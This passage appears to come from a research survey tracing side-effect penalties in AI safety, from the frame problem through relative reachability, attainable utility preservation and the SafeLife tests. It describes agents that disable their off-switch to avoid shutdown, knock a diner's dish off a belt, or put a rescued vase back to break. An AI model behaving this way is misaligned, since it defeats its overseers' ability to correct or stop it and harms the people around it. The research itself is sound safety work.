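A better penalty compares the future under the robot's policy with the future under a passive policy, π_null. The train runs in both futures, so its motion is not penalized. But "passive" is hard to define. If it means that the motors stop, a robot carrying a heavy box drops it. The comparison state then contains the dropped box and whatever it crushed, so the robot would be penalized for setting the box down gently. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison avoids this, because an AI that was never turned on never picked up the box. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting instead from a policy that people know to be safe, though not very good, and improving on it. That requires already having a safe policy.

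Their objection about the spinning fan applies to both comparisons, since it concerns how the state describes the fan. A fan that turns steadily changes all the time if the state records the angle of its blades, but doesn't change at all if the state records its speed. Suppose the robot opens a window and the draught slows the fan from 100 turns a minute to 99. Half a minute later, the blades are half a turn from where they would otherwise have been, the largest possible difference in angle, while the speed differs by one per cent. The unsigned 1985 note about the ball on the curved track made the same observation about predictions.

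The paper also proposes penalties that don't measure distance from any state. A robot could learn a general penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A designer could also penalise the power to cause side effects, to stop a robot from bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, for example. An existing measure of such power, called empowerment, is the precision of an agent's control over its surroundings, in bits. However, a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of control. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it.

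### The trail of the frame problem

Neither Armstrong's 2012 post nor his paper with Levinstein mentions the frame problem. Amodei and colleagues write in a footnote that the problem of side effects "seems related to the frame problem", citing only McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 paper. The penalty on impact was already four years old when they wrote this, so the footnote compares two existing ideas and doesn't explain where the newer one came from.

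"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper in its last pages, in a paragraph about earlier calls for work on safety. Amodei and colleagues say that the 1994 paper proposes to formalise Asimov's First Law and deals mainly with classical planning. They don't mention its constraints against side effects, dont-disturb and restore. Nothing else among their 170 references comes from the logics of action.

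Shah and colleagues take the comparison further, pointing out that the frame problem also arises in formal verification, where people prove that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification of a bank's withdrawal routine says only that the balance falls by the amount withdrawn. A routine that also erases the customer's name would meet it. The specification therefore has to list what the routine must leave unchanged, and Shah and colleagues call such entries "frame properties". They say that reward functions also tend to omit what not to do, and they want a robot to infer the missing part automatically. The impact penalty is closer to verification, where "nothing else changes" is a requirement that the program might violate, than to McCarthy and Hayes's work, where it is a prediction.

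Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, move the comparison from a footnote to their second paragraph. They say that the frame problem and the side effects problem pose "the same challenge", because one requires listing everything an action does not change and the other everything an agent should not change. This compares the lengths of two lists. A patient designer who knew the actions and the fluents could have written out McCarthy and Hayes's long list of frame axioms. The list of things not to damage also depends on what people want, which a designer cannot work out from the actions and fluents alone.

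When they raise the frame problem, the papers by Shah and colleagues and by Krakovna and colleagues both cite McCarthy and Hayes but not Weld and Etzioni. Neither method uses a default rule, circumscription or a successor state axiom. Shah and colleagues' robot uses the state in which people left a room to infer what they wanted, and it knows in advance how the room responds to actions. Krakovna and colleagues give their agent extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Both methods use Markov decision processes, which don't need a law of inertia because their transition functions already give the probability of each next state. This may be why neither paper borrowed the logicians' solutions to the frame problem.

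These citations suggest that AI safety researchers drew a comparison from the logics of action, and that the penalties themselves came from Armstrong's posts and the arguments that followed. But citations can miss influence. STRIPS-style planning is standard material in AI courses, and it treats a state as a list of facts, most of which an action leaves unchanged. Someone who learned that idea in a course would be unlikely to cite anyone for it.

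## 2018 to 2021: what to compare the world with

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty needed billions of variables, and Amodei and colleagues had only sketched theirs. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, wrote the idea in a form simple enough to try out in small simulated worlds. (They revised the paper in 2019, and the formulas here follow the revision.) At each step the agent receives

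$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline, d is the deviation measure and β is a weight that the designer chooses. A penalty of 0.2 points, applied once per broken object, makes the robot in the earlier example go around the vase but still lets it break three eggs to make an omelette that earns 1 point. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette no matter how many points it earned.

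Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a blog post about this work, defines a side effect as a disruption that the agent's objective does not require. The formula penalizes every change, required or not, and relies on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for the necessary ones. Several later failures came from cases where the reward did not. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, accordingly call the penalty a coarse approximation of the part of the reward that specifies how to treat the surroundings whatever the task is. They too link this missing part to the frame problem and cite only McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 paper for it.

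Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at time t if the agent acts normally for the first k steps and then does nothing. The three usual baselines can all be written in this notation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that each one relies on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people.

| Baseline | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s'_t = s_0$ | The world was already in order when the agent began |
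| Inaction | $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$ | Processes under way at the start will put it in order |
| Stepwise inaction | $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$ | Those processes continue and adjust to what the agent does |

If only the agent changes anything, doing nothing leaves every state as it is, so the starting-state and inaction baselines coincide, as they did for Weld and Etzioni. The third baseline then becomes the state just before the last action, the same state used for comparison in Lifschitz's law of inertia.

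### Taking the diner's food

Amodei and colleagues had called the starting-state baseline naive because it penalises the agent for changes that others make. Turner and colleagues note that it even penalises the agent for the movement of a clock's hands. Such a penalty can lead the agent to prevent these changes, a behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues named interference and built a test for.

Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi world is a restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it walks through the dish and knocks it off the belt. They scaled the results so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is taking the food away. An agent without a penalty had no reason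 to prefer either route and scored 0.8. Adding a penalty with the starting-state baseline and a deviation measure that responds to the size of a change lowered the score to 0. The customer eating the dish would have been a lasting departure from the starting state, so the agent knocked the dish off the belt to prevent it.

One measure avoided this problem by accident. It depended only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state. In this world the agent could never get back, whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and the agent had nothing to gain by interfering.

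Turner and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a world where a pallet moves towards a person. Their agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet.

### Saving the vase and putting it back

The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer eats the dish in the comparison world too. Reiter's natural actions allow an equivalent calculation, in which the reasoner leaves out the agent's actions and keeps nature's. In the Sushi world, every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline came close to the best score.

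In the next world, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The baseline is a world in which nobody saves the vase, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for the difference between the two worlds. Suppose it takes the vase off at step 5 and loses 1 point for each later step on which the worlds differ. If it leaves the vase in safety, it loses 15 points, for a total of 35. If it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, it might lose only 3, for a total of 47. With most of the deviation measures, the agent did put the vase back, which is called offsetting.

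Yudkowsky had earlier imagined a case of this problem, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps the death rate at its old level. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni guarded against a mild form by exempting from cleanup whatever the goal logically requires, but the new formula has no such exemption. The designer rewarded removing the vase but not its survival, which was presumably the reason for the task.

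Some penalties avoided this problem. If the measure counts only lost possibilities, and ignores how long it takes to recover them, the agent incurs no penalty for taking a vase off a belt as long as it can put the vase back, so it has nothing to offset.

Naiff and Goel worry more about late offsetting. An agent may have made a large change because its reward outweighed the penalty, or because its designers added the penalty only afterwards. The inaction baseline then gives the agent a reason to reverse the change as far as it can, even years later, when other people have made decisions that depend on the change.

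### Asking again at every step

To fix this, Turner and colleagues compared acting with doing nothing at each time step, starting from the current state. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, the baseline is the world in which it stood still for that one step, and it incurs one penalty. At the next step, standing still would leave the vase safe, so putting it back would count as a new change. The agent incurs a penalty for each action when it takes it, and never for doing nothing. With every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested using this stepwise baseline, the agent kept the vase safe and did not take the diner's food.

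The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects because it accounts for only the agent's last action. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is in the air, intact, and differs little from a vase in the agent's hand. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that last step, so the actual state matches the baseline and the agent receives no penalty for the breakage. The cause lies further back in the history, as with the vase pushed off Reiter's shelf.

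Turner and colleagues worked through a case in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to stay on, so disabling the switch at step 1 should carry a large penalty. But if the agent does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, so the comparison shows little difference. They calculated a penalty of 1, and the agent disables the switch. A comparison with being shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

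### Inaction rollouts, and a door left open

The repair is to look ahead. An inaction rollout is a simulation of what happens from a given state if the agent does nothing more. One runs it twice, from the actual state $s_t$ and from the baseline state $s'_t$, and compares

$$s_{t+k}^{(t)} \quad\text{with}\quad s_{t+k}'^{(t)} \qquad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

For the dropped vase, the first simulation soon contains shards and the second contains a vase still in the agent's hand, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations only at step 9, which is simple but would miss a vase that lands at step 10. Krakovna and colleagues include every later step and give the state k steps ahead the weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, so that the weights add up to 1. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for a vase that breaks two steps after the drop is γ², or 98 per cent,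 of the penalty for breaking it at once.

With rollouts and the stepwise baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent passed all five of their tests, including the off-switch test. With the inaction baseline instead, the same agent put the rescued vase back.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues showed that rollouts still leave a gap. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

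Suppose, for illustration, that the trip earns 10 points, a broken vase loses 5, and closing the door loses 1 for the time it takes. The agent loses 5 points when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and closing it doesn't restore the 5 points. Leaving the door open yields 10 − 5 = 5 points and closing it yields 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent lets the vase break. With the inaction baseline, the agent never left the house in the comparison world, and the vase there is whole. Leaving the door open still yields 5, but closing it yields 10 − 1 = 9.

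The rollout predicted the damage correctly, but the agent is penalised for the damage when it is predicted and then has no incentive to prevent it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which Krakovna posted on the forum LessWrong as Vika, adds a case with a car. Accelerating towards the destination puts the car on course to hit a pedestrian at a red light further on. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, running the red light is the default, and stopping would probably incur a penalty.

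Armstrong also objected that an agent with such a penalty would accept a loss to restrict its own later choices, because its current and later preferences conflict. He first suspected that the baseline caused this conflict. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, then traced it to penalties that contain a search for the agent's best policy, and concluded that resetting the baseline at every step was not the cause.

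### What counts as interfering

The door led Krakovna and colleagues back to the inaction baseline, and they now gave an exact definition of the fault that had discredited the starting state. Let π′ be the baseline policy, for example doing nothing, and let $r_{\text{aux}}$ be whatever extra reward or penalty the designer has added to discourage side effects. Set the task reward to zero. What a policy π then earns from the starting state is

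$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\Big].$$

An interference incentive exists if some policy π earns more reward than the baseline policy π′, that is, if $W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. An agent without a task should have no reason to depart from the default, so if departing earns more reward, the extra reward is its only motive.

Their own method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and in its simplest form it fails this test. They show it in a world with only two states. Read the first as "dish on the belt" and the second as "dish eaten". By default the world moves from the first to the second and can't go back, but the agent can hold it in the first. Let F(0) and F(1) be the chances that a future task will need the dish on the belt or the dish eaten, and let β be the weight on future tasks. Apart from a term that both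 policies share, the default earns γβF(1), while holding on to the dish earns γβ(F(0) + γF(1)), because from the first state one can still reach the second. Interference therefore pays whenever

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

When γ is 0.99 and the two tasks are equally likely, the default earns about 0.5β and interference earns about 0.99β. The incentive to interfere disappears only if tasks that need an eaten dish are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need an uneaten one.

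The revised method brings in a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Let n be the number of steps in which the real agent could reach the goal of some future task, and n′ the number that the reference agent would need from its own position. The real agent earns credit in proportion to

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}.$$

If the customer would have eaten the dish anyway, the reference agent can never put a dish back on the belt, so n′ is infinite and the real agent earns nothing for saving it. More generally, the larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no policy can earn more than $\gamma^{n'}$ on any future task at any step, and an agent that does nothing earns exactly that. In a deterministic world, the method therefore gives the agent no incentive to interfere.

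Krakovna and colleagues checked this in a version of the Sushi world where interfering means taking a longer path. They gave each agent the largest weight on future tasks that still let it do its present task, and counted how often it took the dish per episode. The figures are averages over the last 1,000 of 50,000 episodes.

| Extra reward | Interferences per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 |
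| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 |
| For future tasks, with inaction baseline | 0 |
| For future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 ± 0.07 |
| For future tasks, with inaction baseline, neural network | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

The last two rows use a small neural network to estimate the values that the other agents computed exactly, and they average 50 runs instead of 10. An agent with no extra reward leaves the dish alone, because the longer path gains it nothing. The experiment tests whether adding the extra reward to prevent side effects makes the agent interfere with the dish, which it does without the baseline and almost never does with it. In the worlds that test for broken vases and stuck boxes, the rates of damage were the same with and without the baseline, so preventing interference did not make side effects more common there.

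Chance complicates the definition. Suppose a visitor comes into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the visitor alone when the visitor would break the vase, and to avoid breaking it itself when the visitor would not. This requires a comparison with what would have happened on that particular visit, rather than with an average over all possible visits. In a simulation, one can fix the random numbers and run the world twice, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

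### Offsetting that one wants

If we go back to the inaction baseline, the agent again returns the vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own action, is sometimes right. An agent that opens a door to get to the store should close it afterward, because the open door was only a means of getting there. But the agent should not put the vase back, because it took the vase off the belt to keep it safe. The inaction baseline permits both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline removes both.

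They propose using the task reward to make the distinction. Instead of rewarding the rescue once, the designer rewards every state in which the vase is whole, so the agent loses reward if it puts the vase back. This seems fair to them, since saying what the agent should do includes saying which effects belong to the task. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it pursue such states whatever else it damages. Many tasks have no state that marks their completion and instead give small rewards over time. An agent that keeps receiving reward as long as the vase is whole also has a reason to resist being switched off.

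Krakovna's forum post describes another remedy, which handles both examples when task rewards are occasional. Whenever the agent earns a task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the present state. After the rescue, the vase is safe in the baseline, so putting it back is penalized. On the way to the store, the agent earns no reward until the end, so the baseline is still the house with an intact vase, and the agent closes the door. But if rewards arrive at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline, which doesn't penalize leaving the door open.

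Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which an agent chooses its behaviour for τ steps and compares the result with doing nothing for τ steps. The agent would have a reason to tidy up after itself within that period, for example by closing a door it opened to fetch groceries, but no reason to reverse what it did long ago. Effects that appear after the period ends would still go unpenalized.

Lindner and colleagues prefer to use a graph of what causes what in the agent's surroundings. The consequences of the task are whatever lies downstream of its goal, and the agent should leave those alone but may undo its other effects. In the door example, what happens to the vase is downstream of the door, not of arriving at the store. Logicians had needed the same information in the mid-1990s, because the principle of minimal change did not distinguish a suitcase that springs open from a lock that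 snaps shut. McCain and Turner therefore wrote their general laws with a causal direction. In both cases somebody has to supply that direction. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal state.

### When doing nothing does harm

All the baselines except the starting state rely on inaction, and Lindner and colleagues object that inaction is not always safe, for instance when the agent is driving on a highway. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with what would happen if the driver let go at that moment, but the inaction baseline has it too if the agent takes over a moving car from a human. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in their earlier paper that on a winding road the default outcome is always a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

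They later replied that the baseline should represent what happens by default and need not be safe. Its purpose is to avoid penalizing the agent for bad things that would have happened anyway. When a commenter on the forum asked whether a death by default should count against the agent, Krakovna answered that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died meanwhile, the agent would bear no responsibility. That answer works well for the diner but poorly for the driver, who is responsible for the car because the driver is already at the wheel.

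The alternative is a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues say a default like this can be hard to define without reference to the task, and Lindner and colleagues add that designing a safe policy by hand takes expert knowledge and time, and isn't always feasible. In the comments on the forum post, Turner suggested training a simple policy to represent what normally happens and measuring impact against that. He also liked comparing with the present state, as the law of inertia does, but expected this to make agents avoid shutdown, because a running agent would count its own shutdown as a large change.

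Rollouts have the same difficulty. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after the jump, so the agent can't prepare to land, and the penalty counts a fall that the agent would prevent. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

### Surroundings that react to everything

In some environments, any small disturbance grows until the later state looks nothing like the one that would otherwise have occurred. For example, a robot that crosses a garden eventually changes the weather. Every action then produces a large deviation under both the inaction and stepwise baselines. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the agent will do nothing unless the penalty has a very small weight. They also conclude that with such a weight the agent will act, but the penalty will no longer keep it from doing real damage,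 because the measure scores a hurricane about the same as an ordinary change in the wind. They consider this tolerable when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such consequences, but the agent is useless if merely moving about has them.

The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, since an agent with a powerful model of physics foresees more of these differences. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a bad solution, because it needs prediction to avoid side effects at all. Describing the world more coarsely, as Armstrong and Levinstein advised, is not enough either. The weather shows up in coarse descriptions too, and a capable system may change how it represents the world in order to predict better.

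Lindner and colleagues prefer to return to comparing probabilities, rather than one actual history with one imagined one. Their proposal compares the probability of each later state given the agent's actions, p(sₜ | A), with its probability given the baseline's actions, p(sₜ | B), averaged over every disturbance that the agent doesn't cause. If the chance of a storm is the same either way, the agent isn't penalized for crossing the garden. Christiano had made this point about the sneeze and the hurricane in 2012, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on it.

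The proposal also conflicts with what Krakovna and colleagues asked for in the case of the clumsy visitor. A robot could catch the vase every time the visitor knocks it over, and smash the vase itself on one visit in ten. The probability of a broken vase would stay at 10 per cent, so comparing probabilities would give no penalty, although the robot has interfered with the visitor and broken vases. Comparing particular histories would penalise this robot, but it would also penalise the one in the garden for the effects of the weather.

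### Saying what "nothing" is

Simulated worlds have a do-nothing action because their designers include one. In the Yale shooting problem, the corresponding action was waiting, which needed no description because the law of inertia was supposed to determine what it left unchanged. Calculating a side-effect penalty requires knowing what actually happens while the agent waits, and for many machines it is unclear which behaviour counts as waiting. Armstrong and Levinstein avoided this question by comparing the world with one in which nobody had switched the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues remark that this baseline is hard to express as a policy where there is no do-nothing action, and they take the baseline policy as given.

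For a program that produces text, Naiff and Goel mention an empty string as a neutral point. But an empty reply is a poor neutral point when someone has just asked how to stop a wound from bleeding. The commenter wedrifid also observed in 2012 that a refusal to answer can reveal more than an answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty, still assumes that one of the available actions is a "distinguished baseline action", which the designer has to pick.

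## 2018 to 2026: how to measure the difference, and what the tests showed

After choosing a baseline, a designer still needs a measure of deviation from it. Armstrong's 2012 penalty compared long lists of facts about the world. Most measures proposed since 2018 compare what the agent can do in the current state with what it could do in the baseline state.

### A list of permitted changes

One early proposal still penalized changes to things. In June 2018 Alexander Turner, later the first author of "Conservative Agency", described a method he called whitelisting in *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post he published as TurnTrout. The designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes, and the agent loses points for every other change.

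The agent divides its surroundings into objects. For each object it keeps a probability that the thing is a vase, a heap of shards, a chair and so on. When an action shifts probability from one kind of thing to another, the agent loses points in proportion to the shift, unless the change is on the list W:

$$\bar R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \mathrm{Penalty}_W(s,s').$$

Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure the object in front of it is a vase and 5 per cent sure it is a heap of shards. The robot drives into the object, and the two figures swap. Ninety per cent of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards", so if the penalty for a complete change is 1 point, the robot loses 0.9. Breaking an egg carries no penalty if "egg to broken egg" is on the list of permitted changes. Each entry on the list has a direction, so the list can permit mending vases without permitting breaking them.

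Sandewall's occlusion has the same structure, since it also lets a fact change only if something explicitly allows it. But a logician who forgets a real effect gets a false prediction, whereas a robot becomes overcautious if its designer forgets an acceptable change. TurnTrout described the result of this overcaution as "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior".

He tried the method in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares. The agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases. An agent using the whitelist finished every world without a side effect when the simulated error in its vision was kept to a reasonable level.

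TurnTrout also listed ways the method fails, most of which come from how the agent divides the world into objects. An agent that erases a hard drive with a strong magnet gets no penalty, because the object is still a hard drive. An agent that sees a floor as one object is penalized for breaking it up, but if it comes to see the floor as many tiles, it can carry them off without penalty, because each tile is still a tile. He thought the most serious problem was interference, which he called "clinginess".

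### From changed facts to reachable states

Krakovna and colleagues started from a measure that researchers had used to keep learning agents out of trouble, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. With γ_r at 0.9, a state two steps away has reachability 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. The "unreachability" penalty is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ).

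This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can no longer return to the baseline, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. In the Box world, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point for each step. It can push the box but not pull it. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later, but then the agent ends up on the other side. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so the penalty is 1 on both and the agent takes the shorter one.

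Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

For each state s, one calculates how much less reachable it is from the actual state than from the baseline, then averages these losses over all states.

In an example room, a box is at the left or right and a vase is whole or broken, which makes four states. The robot can move the box back and forth and can break the vase, but it can't mend it. With γ_r set to 1, only permanent losses count. The robot can reach all four states from the starting state, and it still can after moving the box, so the penalty for moving the box is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states where the vase is broken, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. A penalty that counted changed facts would be 1 for either action.

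The spinning fan that troubled Amodei and colleagues also stops being a problem. If a draught leaves the blades half a turn from where they would have been, they will still pass through every angle again, so the robot has not lost access to any of them.

Because the formula counts losses state by state, a gain in one state doesn't cancel a loss in another. This is its advantage over empowerment, which measures the agent's total control. If an agent destroyed the vase but gained some other option, its empowerment could stay the same.

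The measure does rank a hundred broken vases above one, but only just. Each breakage halves the number of states that the robot can still reach, so k broken vases give a penalty of

$$1 - 2^{-k}.$$

That is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. Breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. A person who cares about each vase equally would want something closer to a plain count.

The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the states. Suppose the description distinguishes three positions for the shards, and the robot can push them from one to another. Then the room has eight states, breaking the vase puts two of them out of reach, and the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues don't discuss this case, but they say that people value some states much more than others, and they suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

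### From states to goals

Turner and colleagues replaced the question "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how well could it still do at various goals?" Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent doesn't pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal, and let ∅ be the do-nothing action. Then

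$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|,$$

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The division keeps the penalty from depending on whether the designer counts auxiliary reward in ones or thousands.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to have flowers in the vase, the box by the door and the lamp lit, and the robot could earn 10 points for each. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer earn the 10 points for the flowers. The penalty is those 10 points divided by the total of 30, multiplied by a λ of 0.67, or about 0.22 points. In the earlier example the straight route was worth only 0.125 points more than the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If no auxiliary goal involved the vase, breaking it would carry no penalty.

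Turner and colleagues drew goals at random, giving every state an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 such goals by default, but five were enough in the world with the box. They argue that an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so an agent that preserves a few arbitrary abilities also preserves those that people care about. For example, a random goal rewards some arrangements of the room with the vase intact, because it rewards every state a little.

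The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which can deter an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling its off-switch raises its attainable reward for almost any goal. A measure that counts only losses does not penalize this. In Turner and colleagues' test, relative reachability and a version of AUP that counted only losses both disabled the switch, while AUP with absolute values did not. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline, but they point out that penalizing every gain leaves an agent less room to make changes that people would welcome.

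A λ above 1 makes the agent useless because it never finishes. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the denominator, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67, the agent still gets a reward of 0.33.

Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal per state, where each goal gives 1 point for being in its state. Computing it exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states, so both teams looked for a method that needs less computation.

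### The task after this one

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave a reason for caring about abilities in the first place. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same surroundings. Let F(i) be the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. In a world without chance events, the extra reward in state s is

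$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}.$$

D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because 1 − γ represents the probability that the current task ends at any given step.

Suppose the next task is equally likely to be fetching the vase, three steps away, or the box, five steps away. With γ at 0.99, the sum is (0.970 + 0.951)/2, or about 0.96. If the vase is broken, the first term becomes 0 and the sum falls to about 0.48. With the inaction baseline described in the previous section, the agent's loss equals the relative reachability penalty, provided the environment is deterministic.

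Krakovna and colleagues assume that every state is equally likely to be the next goal. All three measures thus need an assumption about what is worth preserving: every state equally, a set of goals that stands in for the important ones, or a distribution over future tasks. The assumption is easiest to see in the last case, because one can ask whether anybody would want a given task done.

They tested the reward in four gridworlds. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. Box is the world with the corner. The two versions of Soko-coin have two and three boxes, and the agent has to collect as many coins as there are boxes. Each coin disappears when collected, so the agent can't avoid irreversible actions. The figures are side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes.

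| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, neural network | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The agent with a reward for returning to the start loses that reward when it collects its first coin. After that, nothing in its reward discourages side effects, and it shoves the boxes against the walls. The exact version of the future-task reward prevents every side effect but takes too much computation even for three boxes and three coins. The neural network can handle that world but still leaves about one box stuck per episode.

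How much these results show depends on how the researchers set the weight β. In the earlier tests of relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of good behaviour. A designer who could measure that score would have little need for the penalty. For the future-task reward, their rule is to make β as large as the current task allows, which doesn't require knowing what the side effects are.

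### One random goal in SafeLife

Such gridworlds have few states and usually one vase. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley wanted a harder test, so they built SafeLife on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that ordinary trained agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it, and the damage may spread.

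Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli were the first to use AUP successfully there, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agent earned reward either for keeping grey cells alive on marked squares or for removing red ones. Its reward did not depend on the green cells. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the final positions of the green cells with where they would have been if the world had evolved by itself. Disturbing one green pattern added about 4 to the score.

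SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent couldn't learn a goal that assigns each state its own random number. The researchers instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number, whose meaning nobody chose, was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, then 3.9 million steps on the real task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

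| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Red cells | about 75% | equal |
| Grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Grey cells, with devices that create new cells at random | 39% | 111% |

With a cruder penalty, on the number of cells that differ from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. Little changes in those worlds unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is a good baseline. In the last task, where new cells keep appearing, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

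These are good results for a goal that nobody designed, but Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain them. More auxiliary goals had helped in the small gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight worked worse than one. Raising the final λ made the agent more cautious, until it stopped moving at all. The researchers tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but stayed below the unpenalised agent's.

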